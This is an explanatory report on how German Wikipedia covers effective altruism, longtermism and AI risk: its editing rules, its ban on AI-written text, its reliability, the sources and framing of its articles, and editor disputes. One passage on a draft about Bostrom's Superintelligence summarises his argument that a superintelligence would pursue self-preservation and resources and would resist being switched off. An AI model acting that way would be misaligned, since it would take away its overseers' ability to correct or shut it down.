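# German-language Wikipedia on AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism

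## What is the German Wikipedia, and which articles does it have on these subjects?

The German-language Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write mainly for readers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It started on 16 March 2001, two months after the English edition, and has about 3.17 million articles in 2026. Some cover effective altruism, longtermism, and the risks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may pose to humanity. Most of the literature on these ideas is in English, so an encyclopedia article is the first account many German readers find in their own language.

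Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, quoted in the EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism*, describes it as both an intellectual project and a practical one. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI alignment, one part of AI safety, is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, quoted by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains.

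### How a language edition works

Wikipedia had 348 active language editions in December 2026, each with its own articles, editors and rules. Volunteers write the articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, a US non-profit, owns the site and runs the servers, and the association Wikimedia Deutschland supports the German-speaking volunteers. The volunteers defend their edition's independence. In 2014 the Foundation locked a software file on the German site so that even its administrators could not change it. Almost 1,000 people signed an open letter in protest, many German editors left, and the Foundation switched off the locking feature in November 2015.

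A German article may begin as a translation of the English one, or a volunteer may write it from German books and newspapers. Either way, the two articles are then edited separately. If someone corrects a mistake in the English article, the same mistake stays in the German one until someone corrects it there too. Some figures, such as populations, come automatically from Wikidata, a shared database, but editors have to update philosophical arguments by hand in each edition. A new criticism of longtermism may therefore appear in one edition within hours and never be added to the other.

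The German Wikipedia has the third-most articles of any edition, after the English edition and the Cebuano one, which is in a language of the Philippines and was mostly generated by bots. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Knowledge is human* ranks the German edition second, which is correct only if Cebuano is excluded. The association puts the number of volunteers at about 37,000 in an average month, 5,000 of them especially active. This smaller group has the most influence on articles about specialist subjects, and it has shrunk. *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?* (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025), an article in the English Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, puts the number of volunteers at about half that of 2008 and the number of articles at about four times as many, which means roughly eight times as many articles per volunteer. According to the researcher Taha Yasseri, one effect is that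 a few "super editors" write an outsized share of the text and gain influence as others leave.

### The rules that shape an article

Under the rule on a neutral point of view (*Neutraler Standpunkt*), an article reports the significant views on its subject fairly and takes no side. Editors have to decide which views are significant and how much space each gets, which is difficult for a subject like longtermism that has both academic defenders and academic critics. They argue about these choices on the article's public talk page (*Diskussionsseite*). One argument on the German Wikipedia, over whether the Donauturm in Vienna is a "TV tower", ran to about 600,000 characters.

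The German edition's written rules on sources are stricter than the English edition's. Its guideline ranks scholarly publications first and permits other sources, including journalism, only where academic literature on the subject is lacking. This makes it harder to source articles on effective altruism, a young movement that develops many of its ideas on its own websites and forums. Those are affiliated sources, meaning that the movement or organisation being described published them. The German article "Longtermism", in a version from no earlier than late December 2023, cited both journal papers and Effective Altruism Forum posts in its reference list.

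Whether a subject gets an article depends on the notability criteria (*Relevanzkriterien*). These are more specific than English Wikipedia's, with separate guidelines for each field, and editors apply them fairly strictly. For example, the characters of *Star Wars* share a single article, while Hercule Poirot has his own. The writer Andrew Lih found that this reflects a general attitude among German editors, who would rather have no article than a very bad one.

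When a volunteer thinks an article fails the tests, a public deletion discussion (*Löschdiskussion*) follows, and an administrator then decides. If the complaint is about quality, someone usually rewrites the text during the discussion and the article stays. Rewriting doesn't help if the complaint is about notability, and editors seldom agree on what the notability criteria require. Even the edition's millionth article, on Ernie Wasson, was challenged for borderline notability. Notability complaints are the greater threat to articles on think tanks, research institutes and newly coined terms, which make up a good part of the subject matter here.

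### How a new edit reaches readers

Since May 2008, the German Wikipedia has shown most readers the latest reviewed version (*gesichtete Version*) of an article by default, with a note at the top of the page that links to anything newer. If someone without an account adds a sentence about a new book to "Longtermism", the software saves it at once and enters it in the revision history (*Versionsgeschichte*), the public record of every change to the page. Most readers do not see the sentence until an experienced editor has looked at it and marked the page as reviewed.

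Edits usually wait only a short time for review. Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) listed 22,025 users with the right to review on 29 June 2024. Half of the edits by people who had not logged in waited less than half an hour. The average wait was nearly 27 hours because one in twenty took more than three and a half days.

The reviewer checks for obvious vandalism. If the student has misunderstood the book but writes politely and adds a footnote, the sentence will very likely pass. Correcting it then depends on a volunteer who knows the subject, happens to be watching the page, and removes the sentence or raises it on the talk page. Most English Wikipedia articles don't have this review step, so a new sentence is visible to everyone immediately.

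### Text written by AI

In February 2026 the German volunteers voted for a complete ban on text generated or edited by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) gives the result as 208 to 108. Opponents had argued during the vote that so large a step needed a two-thirds majority, and the 65.8 percent in favor fell just short of that.

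The ban covers talk pages as well as articles, though even some of its supporters thought including talk pages was excessive. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, repeat offenders can lose their editing rights permanently, but only on very clear evidence. Editors may still use AI to correct spelling and grammar and to find material that they then assess themselves, but they may not copy its suggestions for phrasing. They may also post machine translations from other language editions once they have checked them fully. This exception matters for articles on AI risk because machine translation is the quickest way to produce a German article from an English one.

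Supporters wanted "by humans, for humans" to serve as a seal of quality, and pointed out that models still invent facts. Judging from heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*, the strongest objection was that nobody can reliably prove that a model wrote a given paragraph, so the rule invites endless disputes over suspected AI use. The policy also excludes recognisably AI-generated texts as references, yet many reputable journals now let researchers write with AI tools if they disclose it. The German Wikipedia, which prefers scholarly sources, could therefore end up rejecting some of them, presumably sooner in AI research than in most fields.

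Enforcement is easiest in the most obvious cases, because a separate rule lets administrators delete an article immediately, without the usual discussion, if it is recognisably unreviewed model output or if its references are implausible or plainly made up. Volunteers look up ISBNs to check that cited books exist, and use software filters to flag suspicious edits.

English Wikipedia tightened its own rule a month later, so the contrast people drew in February between a strict German edition and a lenient English one is mostly out of date. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that model-generated content is now banned in both new and existing English articles. The remaining difference is that English editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to a paragraph and accept some of them after review, while German editors may accept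 only minor corrections, such as fixed commas.

### How reliable the edition is

In 2007 the computer magazine *c't* examined 56 entries and found no more errors in German Wikipedia than in its commercial competitors. The same year the magazine *Stern* commissioned a comparison of 50 articles with the online Brockhaus, then the leading German encyclopedia. On a scale where 1 is best, the analysts gave Wikipedia 1.6 for accuracy and Brockhaus 2.3, though they found Brockhaus easier to read. In 2015, however, a group of young historians checked the article on the Katyn massacre, which Wikipedia's authors had rated "excellent", and reported more than 130 factual errors.

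On 5 July 2025, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, a national weekend newspaper, published the largest recent check. Its reporters selected more than 1,000 articles with Wikipedia's "random article" function. They had an AI system flag anything odd, and the newspaper's archive staff then examined what it had flagged. A mistake counted only if two people were convinced of it.

More than a third of the pages had a problem. At least 20 percent contained outdated information, and a reader could easily tell in only half of those cases. Almost as many contained something that had never been true. heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information* and Nieberg (2026), in *How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?*, a report for Deutsche Welle, both round the total to about 40 percent. The two categories add up to nearly 40 percent, but some pages presumably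 fall into both, which would explain the lower figure.

The outdated facts were mostly mundane. The number of Levi's shops dated from 2009. The article on Indonesian gave it 160 million speakers, though the figure passed 200 million long ago. Sweden's highest peak was out of date because melting had made it the second highest. If the 20 percent holds across the whole edition, more than 600,000 articles are outdated, while about 8,000 carried Wikipedia's warning notice for outdated text.

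With a sample of this size, the sampling error on the 20 percent is about two and a half points either way, so the order of magnitude is safe. The true rate would be higher if the AI system overlooked mistakes, because human checkers never saw those. It could also be lower, because volunteers showed that some of the alleged errors were not errors, and the newspaper conceded that it had been wrong about the course of a Scottish road. "Problem" is also a broad category, in which an outdated count of jeans shops and a false claim about a person's views each count as one faulty page.

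The Wikimedia Foundation replied that Wikipedia is not a news site. The volunteers were more receptive. They copied the newspaper's list of articles onto a wiki page and had dealt with about a quarter of the issues by the time Smallbones and Kolbe wrote, two weeks later. Leonhard Dobusch, a professor of organisational science in Innsbruck, proposed that the Foundation pay around 50 people to keep articles current, at a cost of about €5 million a year. A representative of Wikimedia Deutschland ruled that out. Some of the newspaper's readers wrote in to say that they had tried to correct Wikipedia and been rebuffed, sometimes rudely.

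The check gives only a base rate of faults for any single article on AI or effective altruism, because it sampled roughly one article in 3,000 across all subjects. But the most common fault was outdated information, and articles about AI go out of date much faster than those on slow-changing subjects such as mountains.

### The articles

Three German articles on these subjects are confirmed. "Longtermism" keeps its English name.

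| German title | English counterpart | Version | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effektiver Altruismus | Effective altruism | No dated text found | Not established |
| Longtermism | Longtermism | Reference list, late December 2023 or after | At least 15 different works cited |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Eliezer Yudkowsky | June 2024, lead only | Three sentences, about 30 words |

The lead, the text before an article's first heading, can be very brief. In the June 2024 copy, the lead of Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as an American AI researcher and author who works on decision theory and the consequences of AI, and gives his place of residence.

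Searches found no German article text under "Superintelligenz", "Technologische Singularität" (technological singularity), "Nick Bostrom" or "TESCREAL", an acronym that critics use for a group of ideologies including effective altruism and longtermism. This is only weak evidence that the articles don't exist, since it would be surprising if an edition of more than three million articles had nothing on Bostrom. It is also unclear whether the edition has articles under "KI-Sicherheit" (AI safety), "AI-Alignment", "Existenzielles Risiko" (existential risk), "William MacAskill" or "Future of Life Institute".

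A volunteer's personal workspace on the German site, outside the encyclopedia itself, contains a draft article about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under its German title, *Superintelligenz: Szenarien einer kommenden Revolution*. Anyone can read the draft, but Wikipedia's ordinary search does not show it.

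## What do the German articles say, and how does their framing differ from the English ones?

A fair comparison needs German and English texts from about the same date, and those are scarce. The available German material includes the complete lead of the Yudkowsky article and a list of sources for "Longtermism". Searches found no text of "Effektiver Altruismus", so its definition, its sections, the people and organisations it names and its treatment of the FTX collapse remain unknown. The English article on the movement is still worth reading first, because its framing has changed so much since 2021 that a German translation could differ from it simply because the translation is older.

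### Effective altruism

In a version from October 2021 or later, the English article defined effective altruism as a philosophy and social movement that advocates using evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to benefit others. The 2026 version opens by describing it as a movement that "advocates impartially calculating benefits and prioritizing causes to provide the greatest good". The next sentence keeps the older definition, but puts it in quotation marks and attributes it to proponents.

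The older version presented the movement's description of itself as fact, while the newer one opens with something that sounds a lot like utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing the most well-being overall. Further down, the same article includes the view of the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that a modest form of effective altruism is compatible with many moral views.

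The criticism in the lead has become milder over the same period. In February 2024, Wikipedia's *Effective altruism* put the number of active members at about 7,000, called them a "tight subculture" linked to Silicon Valley, and mentioned a culture in the San Francisco Bay Area that critics had described as toxic and sexually exploitative towards women. By 2026 the lead no longer mentioned a subculture, and the passage about the Bay Area culture had been narrowed to say that some women criticise what they describe as a culture of sexual misconduct among some participants.

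The 2024 and 2026 versions of the English lead both mention the 2022 bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded. The 2024 version describes him as a major funder of the movement's causes, and the 2026 version as a major funder of "some organisations" in it. A German article whose lead was translated from English in early 2024 and never updated would now look harsher than the English one, even though no German editor had chosen to make it harsher.

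The body of the 2026 English article covers history first, then philosophy and the choice of causes. Its editors mostly put objections beside the ideas they concern, often with a reply. In the discussion of impartiality, the principle that everyone's well-being counts equally, William Schambra argues that giving between people who know each other is stronger and more common than detached charity, and that democracy depends on such personal giving. Richard Pettigrew answers that many effective altruists feel more dismay at the suffering of strangers than many people do. One passage, uncomfortable for MacAskill, describes how he was asked in a 2015 debate whether to save a child or a Picasso from a burning building, and chose the Picasso because it could be sold for charity. He later endorsed a definition under which effective altruists do the most good they can without violating other obligations,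 such as any they have to people nearby.

AI has a small place in the English lead. Risks to humanity's long-term future come last in the list of causes, after global health, inequality and animal welfare. AI safety appears only as one of the niche fields in which the movement's charities have more than a small share. AI is more prominent in the history section, which traces the movement to three communities. One formed around charity evaluation, another around donation pledges and career choice, and the third consisted of Yudkowsky's institute, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the forum LessWrong.

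German Wikipedia editors could have borrowed from German organisations' own descriptions of effective altruism. *Effektiver Altruismus*, by the humanist foundation Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, defines it as a philosophy and social movement that aims to use limited time and money optimally to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, as comprehensively as possible. It is unconfirmed whether German Wikipedia's definition resembles this one, but the wording is distinctive enough to recognise. The English leads use "others" or "the greatest good" and mention animals as one cause among several, while "sentient beings" includes animals from the first sentence.

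Even the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's own translation, *Effective Altruism*, changes the meaning slightly by leaving "as comprehensively as possible" out of the definition. This drops the half of the aim that concerns how much each being is helped.

The Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, a charitable association in Berlin, was no longer active as of 2025, so any German text that still presents it as a working organisation is out of date.

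German editors can draw on scholarship in German, some of it critical. Lumer (2021), in *Wie effizient sollen Altruisten handeln?*, asks how efficiently altruists ought to act and whether the moral pursuit of efficiency goes too far. The philanthropy researcher Georg von Schnurbein, in *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung*, examines the movement from the perspective of fundraising charities. He cites a 2020 study that put donations made by effective altruist criteria in Germany at about €11.3 million, roughly 0.1% of the €11.7 billion donated in total. This suggests that the movement in Germany had far more press attention than money, the kind of local fact a translation from English would miss. Anzinger (2022), in *Der Effektive Altruismus und die Gabe*, a thesis from Hamburg, compares effective altruism with theories of the gift.

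It is unknown whether "Effektiver Altruismus" cites any of the three. None of them is in the stored source list for "Longtermism", though they would be somewhat less relevant there.

### Longtermism

The stored reference list for the German "Longtermism" article has 18 entries but only 15 different works, because Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk appears three times and an essay by the philosopher Alice Crary twice. The list groups references by the website they link to, so it may omit some sources, particularly printed books without a link. It doesn't include the best-known longtermist books, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, but the article may still cite them.

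| Kind of source | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Published by effective altruist or longtermist organisations, or by such authors on their own sites | 7 |
| Scholarly publications by leading advocates | 2 |
| Announcement of an explanatory article by Our World in Data | 1 |
| Web pages with no publisher recorded | 2 |
| Critical essays | 2 |
| German book on management | 1 |

The seven works in the first row are a forum post by MacAskill, two pieces by the writer Fin Moorhouse, a working paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, and pages from the Forethought Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Reducing Suffering. Wilkinson's paper could equally count as scholarship, since it came from an institute at Oxford, but at least nine of the fifteen works would still come from people or bodies inside the movement. Relying on them is harmless for simple facts, such as who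 works at an institute, but more of a problem for the arguments.

For example, the list includes Wilkinson's paper defending what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be worth more than a certainty of a large one. Many arguments for spending money on preventing human extinction rely on something like this, because each donation changes the odds very little while the number of possible future people is vast. Plenty of philosophers reject fanaticism, but the list includes no paper arguing against it.

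Both critical essays are severe. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, writing for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, warn that longtermism may become a Trojan horse for the interests of a few. The title of Crary's essay calls it a toxic ideology. Almost all the sources in the footnotes are by committed supporters or committed opponents. The list lacks the milder objection from people who agree that future generations matter but doubt that anyone can predict the effects of their actions centuries ahead.

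The sources do balance each other on "Our Common Agenda", a 2021 report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Kaspersen and Wallach were surprised to find longtermism throughout it. Moorhouse welcomes the report in a summary that quotes Ord, who had advised on it, as amazed at how many of its proposals concerned future generations. The German footnotes quote both passages in English, which preserves the exact wording but means that readers who don't know English can't check them.

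The only German work in the list is a 2008 chapter from Jean-Marcel Kobi's *Die Balance im Management*, which appeared about nine years before MacAskill and Ord introduced the word "longtermism". The quoted passage equates long-term thinking with sustainable thinking and defines sustainable development as meeting present needs without limiting the options of later generations. This makes the idea more familiar to German readers, because sustainability (*Nachhaltigkeit*) is an everyday political term in Germany. But it could also make longtermism look less radical than it is, since a company's planning for the next generation has little in common with Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

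The access dates in the footnotes give a rough idea of how the article grew. One is from 13 November 2021, four are from mid-May 2023, one is from 30 June 2023 and eight are from 18 to 23 December 2023. The management book has no access date. Both critical essays belong to the May and June group, and none of the eight works from December is plainly critical. An access date records when somebody opened a page, not when the sentence citing it was added, but it looks as if a burst of editing in December 2023 added a good deal of sympathetic or organisational material to an article that already cited critics.

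The evidence on the English article comes mainly from its lead. Two weeks before the earliest German access date, Wikipedia's *Longtermism* (2021) defined longtermism as an ethical stance that gives priority to improving the long-term future, and described it as a primary motivation for efforts to reduce existential risks. It took its summary of the main argument from Vox journalist Sigal Samuel: future people matter as much as people alive today, there may be very many of them, and we can affect their lives for the better.

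By February 2024, about two months after the last German access date, Wikipedia had changed the wording to efforts that "claim to" reduce existential risks, which casts doubt on whether they do. A translator could easily drop "claim to", and a German article based on the 2021 lead would never have included it.

The stored German source list contains no newspaper or news-magazine journalism, whereas the 2021 English lead relied on a Vox journalist's summary for its central argument. This fits the stricter German guideline on sources. But excluding journalism does little to make the sources independent when they include a forum post by one of longtermism's founders. English Wikipedia has a similar problem in places. In 2026 its article on the Centre for Effective Altruism carried one notice that it relied excessively on primary sources and another, from September, that it needed updating.

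### Eliezer Yudkowsky

The German and English leads on Yudkowsky are the most directly comparable, since both date from 2024. The English lead described him as an AI researcher and writer best known for popularising ideas about friendly AI, AI designed from the start to have goals that benefit people. It also mentioned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, and his influence on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

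In June 2024, the lead of the German Wikipedia article included none of this. The closest phrase was that he works on the consequences of AI development, which could also describe an economist studying unemployment. The last of the lead's three sentences gave his location as Redwood City, California.

Length explains most of this gap. Both editions call him a researcher, neither lead criticises him, and the German text is too short to say much else. But even with only three sentences, the editor chose to include the town where he lives and leave out the idea he is known for. Someone who looked him up after reading about him in a newspaper would not learn why the newspaper had mentioned him. One more sentence would fix that, and it would need only a source on his career, not a new one on AI risk.

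### The draft on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The draft on Bostrom's book, in a volunteer's personal workspace, is an unfinished translation from English. The German lead sits directly above the English text it came from, and everything after that, including the synopsis and the critical reception, is still in English. The newest access date in the references is 11 October 2015.

The translator stayed close to the original. "Machine brains" surpassing human brains became machines surpassing humans, "human computer scientists" became the human developers of artificial intelligence, and a catastrophe for "humans" became one for humanity (*Menschheit*). The translator also kept the two English newspaper reviews that supported these sentences, and used an English apostrophe in "Bostrom's Buch". The only added information is that the audiobook is in English.

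These edits don't alter the argument, so the German article keeps the English article's emphasis as well as its facts. Bostrom claims that a machine with greater general intelligence than ours could replace us as the dominant form of life, perhaps after improving itself faster than its developers could. In both languages, the lead first attributes this claim to the book, then describes the self-improvement and the possible catastrophe in a sentence with no attribution.

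The untranslated English synopsis is harder to handle because it presents most of Bostrom's arguments as facts about superintelligence, though some researchers dispute them. It states that a superintelligence will generate goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, whatever its final goal. Its example is an AI whose only aim is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and which could turn the whole Earth into computing material to do so. The synopsis adds that a superintelligence would resist being switched off, and that most goals lead to unforeseen and undesirable results once someone turns them into code. German has a verb form for reported speech, the *Konjunktiv I*, which lets a writer mark a whole paragraph as someone else's view without repeating "Bostrom argues". Whoever finished the translation would have to choose between that form and the indicative,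 which would make the German encyclopedia appear to agree with him.

The section on the book's reception is reasonably balanced. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praise the book, the *Financial Times* finds its case for preparing early convincing, and *The Economist* calls much of it speculation but still valuable. Some of Bostrom's colleagues consider nuclear war a greater threat. But all the reviews come from British or American publications. The draft uses the title of the book's German edition but includes nothing on what German reviewers thought of it. The navigation boxes and categories at the bottom are also English ones, including a category for existential risk from AI.

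German material on the subject appeared soon after the draft. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a 17-page discussion paper co-written by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, came out that November. It covers unemployment, superintelligence and artificial consciousness, and holds that some of these risks deserve to be taken very seriously even if their probability is low. The Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus published it, so citing it would have added a German source to the draft but not an independent one.

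### Artificial intelligence more broadly

Two broader German articles touch on AI risk, and their source lists are very different. *Artificial General Intelligence (German Wikipedia)* covers AI that could match humans across most intellectual tasks. Its stored source list, which again may be incomplete, has 23 distinct works, with access dates up to April 2024. All are in English, and nearly all are scholarly.

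Only two of them are about danger, a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposed responses to catastrophic risk and a 2023 systematic review of the risks by McLean and colleagues. Many of the others are about whether a machine could think or feel. They include Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, John Searle's argument that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them, and Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat. In another paper, from 2020, Ragnar Fjelland argues that general AI will not be realised.

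This choice of sources emphasises a philosophical puzzle more than a safety problem. An AI that competently pursues a goal can be dangerous whether or not it has experiences or understands anything in Searle's sense. A reader who comes away doubting that machines can have minds might wrongly conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

*Superintelligence (English Wikipedia)* draws on quite different sources. Its June 2025 reference list combines technical papers on language models with news reports and pages from OpenAI, Anthropic, Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's own website. It includes a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences and a 2022 paper on why deep learning might produce systems with unwanted goals.

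Some of the contrast comes from the subjects, since an article on superintelligence has more reason to discuss control than one on general intelligence. Some also comes from the 14 months between the two lists. The English sources are closer to current research, but they are not always cited carefully. One reference attributes a 2023 paper called "GPT-4 and Beyond" to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, but the identifier beside it belongs to a different paper, on how language models may affect jobs.

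The other German article, *Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz (German Wikipedia)*, covers the ethics of AI and draws most on German debates. Its October 2024 list includes a 2017 federal transport ministry publication on automated driving and links to the Bundestag and the German Ethics Council. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin discuss whether a self-driving car may weigh lives against each other when a crash is unavoidable. Other works deal with autonomous weapons, whether a machine can be a moral agent, and who is responsible when a learning system does harm.

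The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, appears once, for its AI principles. The closest thing to the alignment problem in the list is a 1960 paper in *Science*, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The list also includes the refutation that Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of game-playing programs, published the same year. A German reader can therefore reach the central worry of AI safety through two sources unconnected to effective altruism.

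Searches found no German article text on AI alignment, existential risk or superintelligence to compare with these two. The newest German copy, on AI ethics, dates from October 2024, so none of the copies covers events in 2025 or 2026. It is unknown whether the current versions do.

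## What have editors disputed about these articles?

Searches found no German talk page, revision history or deletion discussion for "Effektiver Altruismus", "Longtermism", "Superintelligenz", "Künstliche Intelligenz" or any effective altruist organisation or person, so it is unknown what German editors have disputed in those articles. The nearest German case concerns a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. More is known about disputes on English Wikipedia and about the effective altruism supporters who organised to edit it.

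### A German deletion discussion

The Stiftung für die Rechte zukünftiger Generationen (SRzG), or Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, works on a subject that overlaps with longtermism, though it is not an effective altruist body. Someone asked for its German Wikipedia article to be deleted. According to SRzG (2024), the requester concealed a dislike of some of the foundation's positions, which went against the neutral point of view. Many long-standing volunteers took part in the six-week discussion and fundamentally revised the article, and an administrator then gave a ruling. The title of the foundation's account refers to a "large-scale deletion" of the entry, so much of the text was probably removed. It is not established whether the article survived.

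This is one side's version, and its main complaint is fairly weak because the neutrality rule covers what an article says. Someone who dislikes a foundation can still be right that its article fails the notability criteria or reads like a brochure. In 2023 volunteers also discussed the article in a German Wikipedia project on paid writing, which suggests they had asked who wrote it. An article on an effective altruist organisation could easily raise the same question.

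### Disputes on English Wikipedia

In 2015 an English Wikipedia editor complained that the article on effective altruism relied on sources from the movement's own organisations, and a warning tag was added. The same complaint would apply to the footnotes of the German "Longtermism" article. A tag only warns readers, so someone still has to find independent sources and rewrite the text around them.

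English editors later argued over the term "effective altruists". The term is awkward for an encyclopedia because it seems to imply, as praise, that these people are altruists and that their altruism works. In a July 2025 copy, the lead of English Wikipedia's *Effective altruism* says that people who pursue the movement's goals "are sometimes called effective altruists", which reports the term without endorsing it. A German editor would also have to choose between using *effektive Altruisten* and only reporting that others use it.

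On the English Wikipedia's *Talk:Longtermism* page, one editor objected that the article treated "longtermism" and "long-termism" as the same thing and gave "short-termism" as the opposite. The editor was right that these are different ideas. Long-termism, the opposite of short-termism, is a business term for looking after a company's profits over many years, while longtermism is a claim about moral value. The German article, which cites a management book, could draw the same objection.

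German speakers have also argued outside Wikipedia about what to call longtermism in German. *"Longtermismus" (longtermism eingedeutscht)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a Germanised form of the word. One commenter replied that the field already had a name, *Zukunftsethik* (ethics of the future), and linked to a German Wikipedia article with that title. German-speaking philosophers have published on the subject for decades. Hans Jonas argued for a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist, and in 1988 Dieter Birnbacher developed a utilitarian ethics of the future that included an argument for a large population. The commenter suggested *Langzeitethik* (long-term ethics) for longtermism, but admitted having read none of the books.

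If longtermism is a recent branch of *Zukunftsethik*, a German article ought to introduce Jonas and Birnbacher before MacAskill and explain what MacAskill added. If it is a separate idea, an article under its English name makes sense. German Wikipedia uses the English name, and the stored source list doesn't include the German books by Jonas or Birnbacher. Longtermism therefore comes across as an imported idea, with little sign that German philosophers had already worked on much the same question.

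Some disputes on English Wikipedia were about whether a subject should have an article. Attempts to create one called "Existential risk" failed, partly because the article on global catastrophic risk already covered the material. German Wikipedia may also cover the subject under another title, so the lack of a page called "Existenzielles Risiko" wouldn't show that German editors had rejected it.

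In August 2018 two editors of the English Wikipedia disagreed about the box of links on articles about effective altruism. One had removed LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, from the list of organisations, arguing that a forum is not an organisation and that the only source offered said merely that it had "played a role" in the movement's development. The other thought LessWrong deserved a mention because its subculture overlaps so much with effective altruism's, but agreed that this needed a reliable source. By 2026 the English article's history section counted LessWrong among the movement's origins.

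Supporters also tried to get the main English article recognised as a "good article", a grade volunteer reviewers give to articles that meet set criteria. By December 2021 they were working from a reviewer's list of improvements. One of them asked Forum readers for help with the definition of effective altruism and linked to the talk page discussion about it. Searches did not find the reviewer's objections, or those in the 2022 review.

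The people invited to discuss the definition, the most consequential sentence in the article, were mostly supporters of the movement. In the years that followed, the English lead moved away from the movement's own definition, so if the supporters did win that argument, the result didn't last.

### WikiProject Effective Altruism

A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who work together on articles about one subject. In 2013, a user with only four edits unsuccessfully proposed one for effective altruism. On 27 November 2021, *Wikipedia editing is important, tractable, and neglected* (imp4rtial and Stafforini, 2021) urged members of the Effective Altruism Forum to edit Wikipedia and pointed out that no such project existed. Someone soon proposed one. The proposal needed support from at least 6 to 12 active Wikipedia editors, and imp4rtial asked interested Forum readers to express support on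 the proposal page. It passed, and people began signing up on 3 December.

In May 2024, Wikipedia's WikiProject Effective Altruism listed 22 participants. Some stated their connection to the movement, for example by saying they belonged to a university effective altruism group. The project covered people and organisations that identify with the movement, along with subjects that many of its members care about, such as neglected tropical diseases, the Biological Weapons Convention and the problem of controlling AI. Its examples included a category of 33 pages on existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

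The project told participants to prefer independent secondary sources, and warned that Wikipedia does not treat self-published material from the Effective Altruism Forum or the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as reliable and independent. By that standard, the Forum post by MacAskill in the footnotes of the German "Longtermism" article would be a poor source for anything except his own views.

The instructions on priorities are easier to criticise. Participants were to judge an article's importance partly "from the perspective of effective altruism". WikiProjects commonly rate articles by their importance to the project's subject, but this one also claimed that improving some articles could easily be 1,000 times more socially valuable than improving others. Volunteers who believe that have a reason to push harder than those who are simply interested in a subject.

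Of the project's 232 articles that had a quality grade by May 2024, three had reached "good" or the highest grade, "featured". More than half had a C, meaning useful to a casual reader but with major gaps. Many of these articles would have existed without the project, so the grades are weak evidence of its effect. Its list of new articles had a single entry, from 4 December 2021, for the book *The Alignment Problem*. The last dated sign-up was on 28 November 2023, and by May 2024 the page carried a notice that the project was probably inactive. This low activity gives little support to the worry that an organised group of supporters took over English Wikipedia's coverage.

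### The conflict of interest

The case for editing is that Wikipedia articles have many readers, people tend to trust them, and plenty of articles on important subjects are incomplete or badly written. imp4rtial and Stafforini argue that too few people fix these articles because editors are unpaid and get little recognition, and that altruists should edit articles with many readers, important subjects and influential audiences.

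Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia articles affect what people do. In a 2017 study, Hinnosaar and colleagues found that adding about two paragraphs and a photo to a city's Wikipedia page raised the number of nights tourists spent there by about 9% in the tourist season. Thompson and Hanley found in the same year that papers cited on Wikipedia later received more academic citations. Neither study was about moral philosophy, and choosing a holiday is a much smaller matter than changing one's ethics. If the findings also apply to ethics, there is more reason for caution, since a slanted paragraph would have an effect too.

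English Wikipedia strongly discourages people from editing articles about themselves, their friends, their employers or others with whom they have financial or other relationships. The rule clearly covers an employee of 80,000 Hours who edits the article on 80,000 Hours. It is less clear whether it covers a student who edits the article on longtermism and gives to charities that effective altruists recommend. If belief alone disqualified editors, Catholics couldn't edit the article on the Pope. But someone who has built a career plan and a circle of friends around a movement has more at stake than someone who merely agrees with it.

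Supporters had recognized the risks of self-promotion on Wikipedia by 2013. *The value of Wikipedia contributions in social sciences*, a Reducing Suffering essay from that year that the Forum post draws on, warns against it because it would make enemies and damage the cause. The essay recommends adding material when one comes across it or already knows the subject well.

By mid-2017 one contributor had paid people to write English Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia permits this if the editors disclose it, but other volunteers regard it with suspicion. They deleted many of the articles, and the contributor nearly lost the text of several. Replying to the 2021 post, the contributor warned Forum readers that mentioning noble goals or page views would only look like more evidence of a conflict of interest. Recruiting editors through the Forum could also bring accusations of canvassing (rallying outsiders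 to one side of a discussion). imp4rtial concluded more narrowly from the affair that editors should avoid paid editing, respect the rules, look for real gaps, and stay away from anything that resembles promotion.

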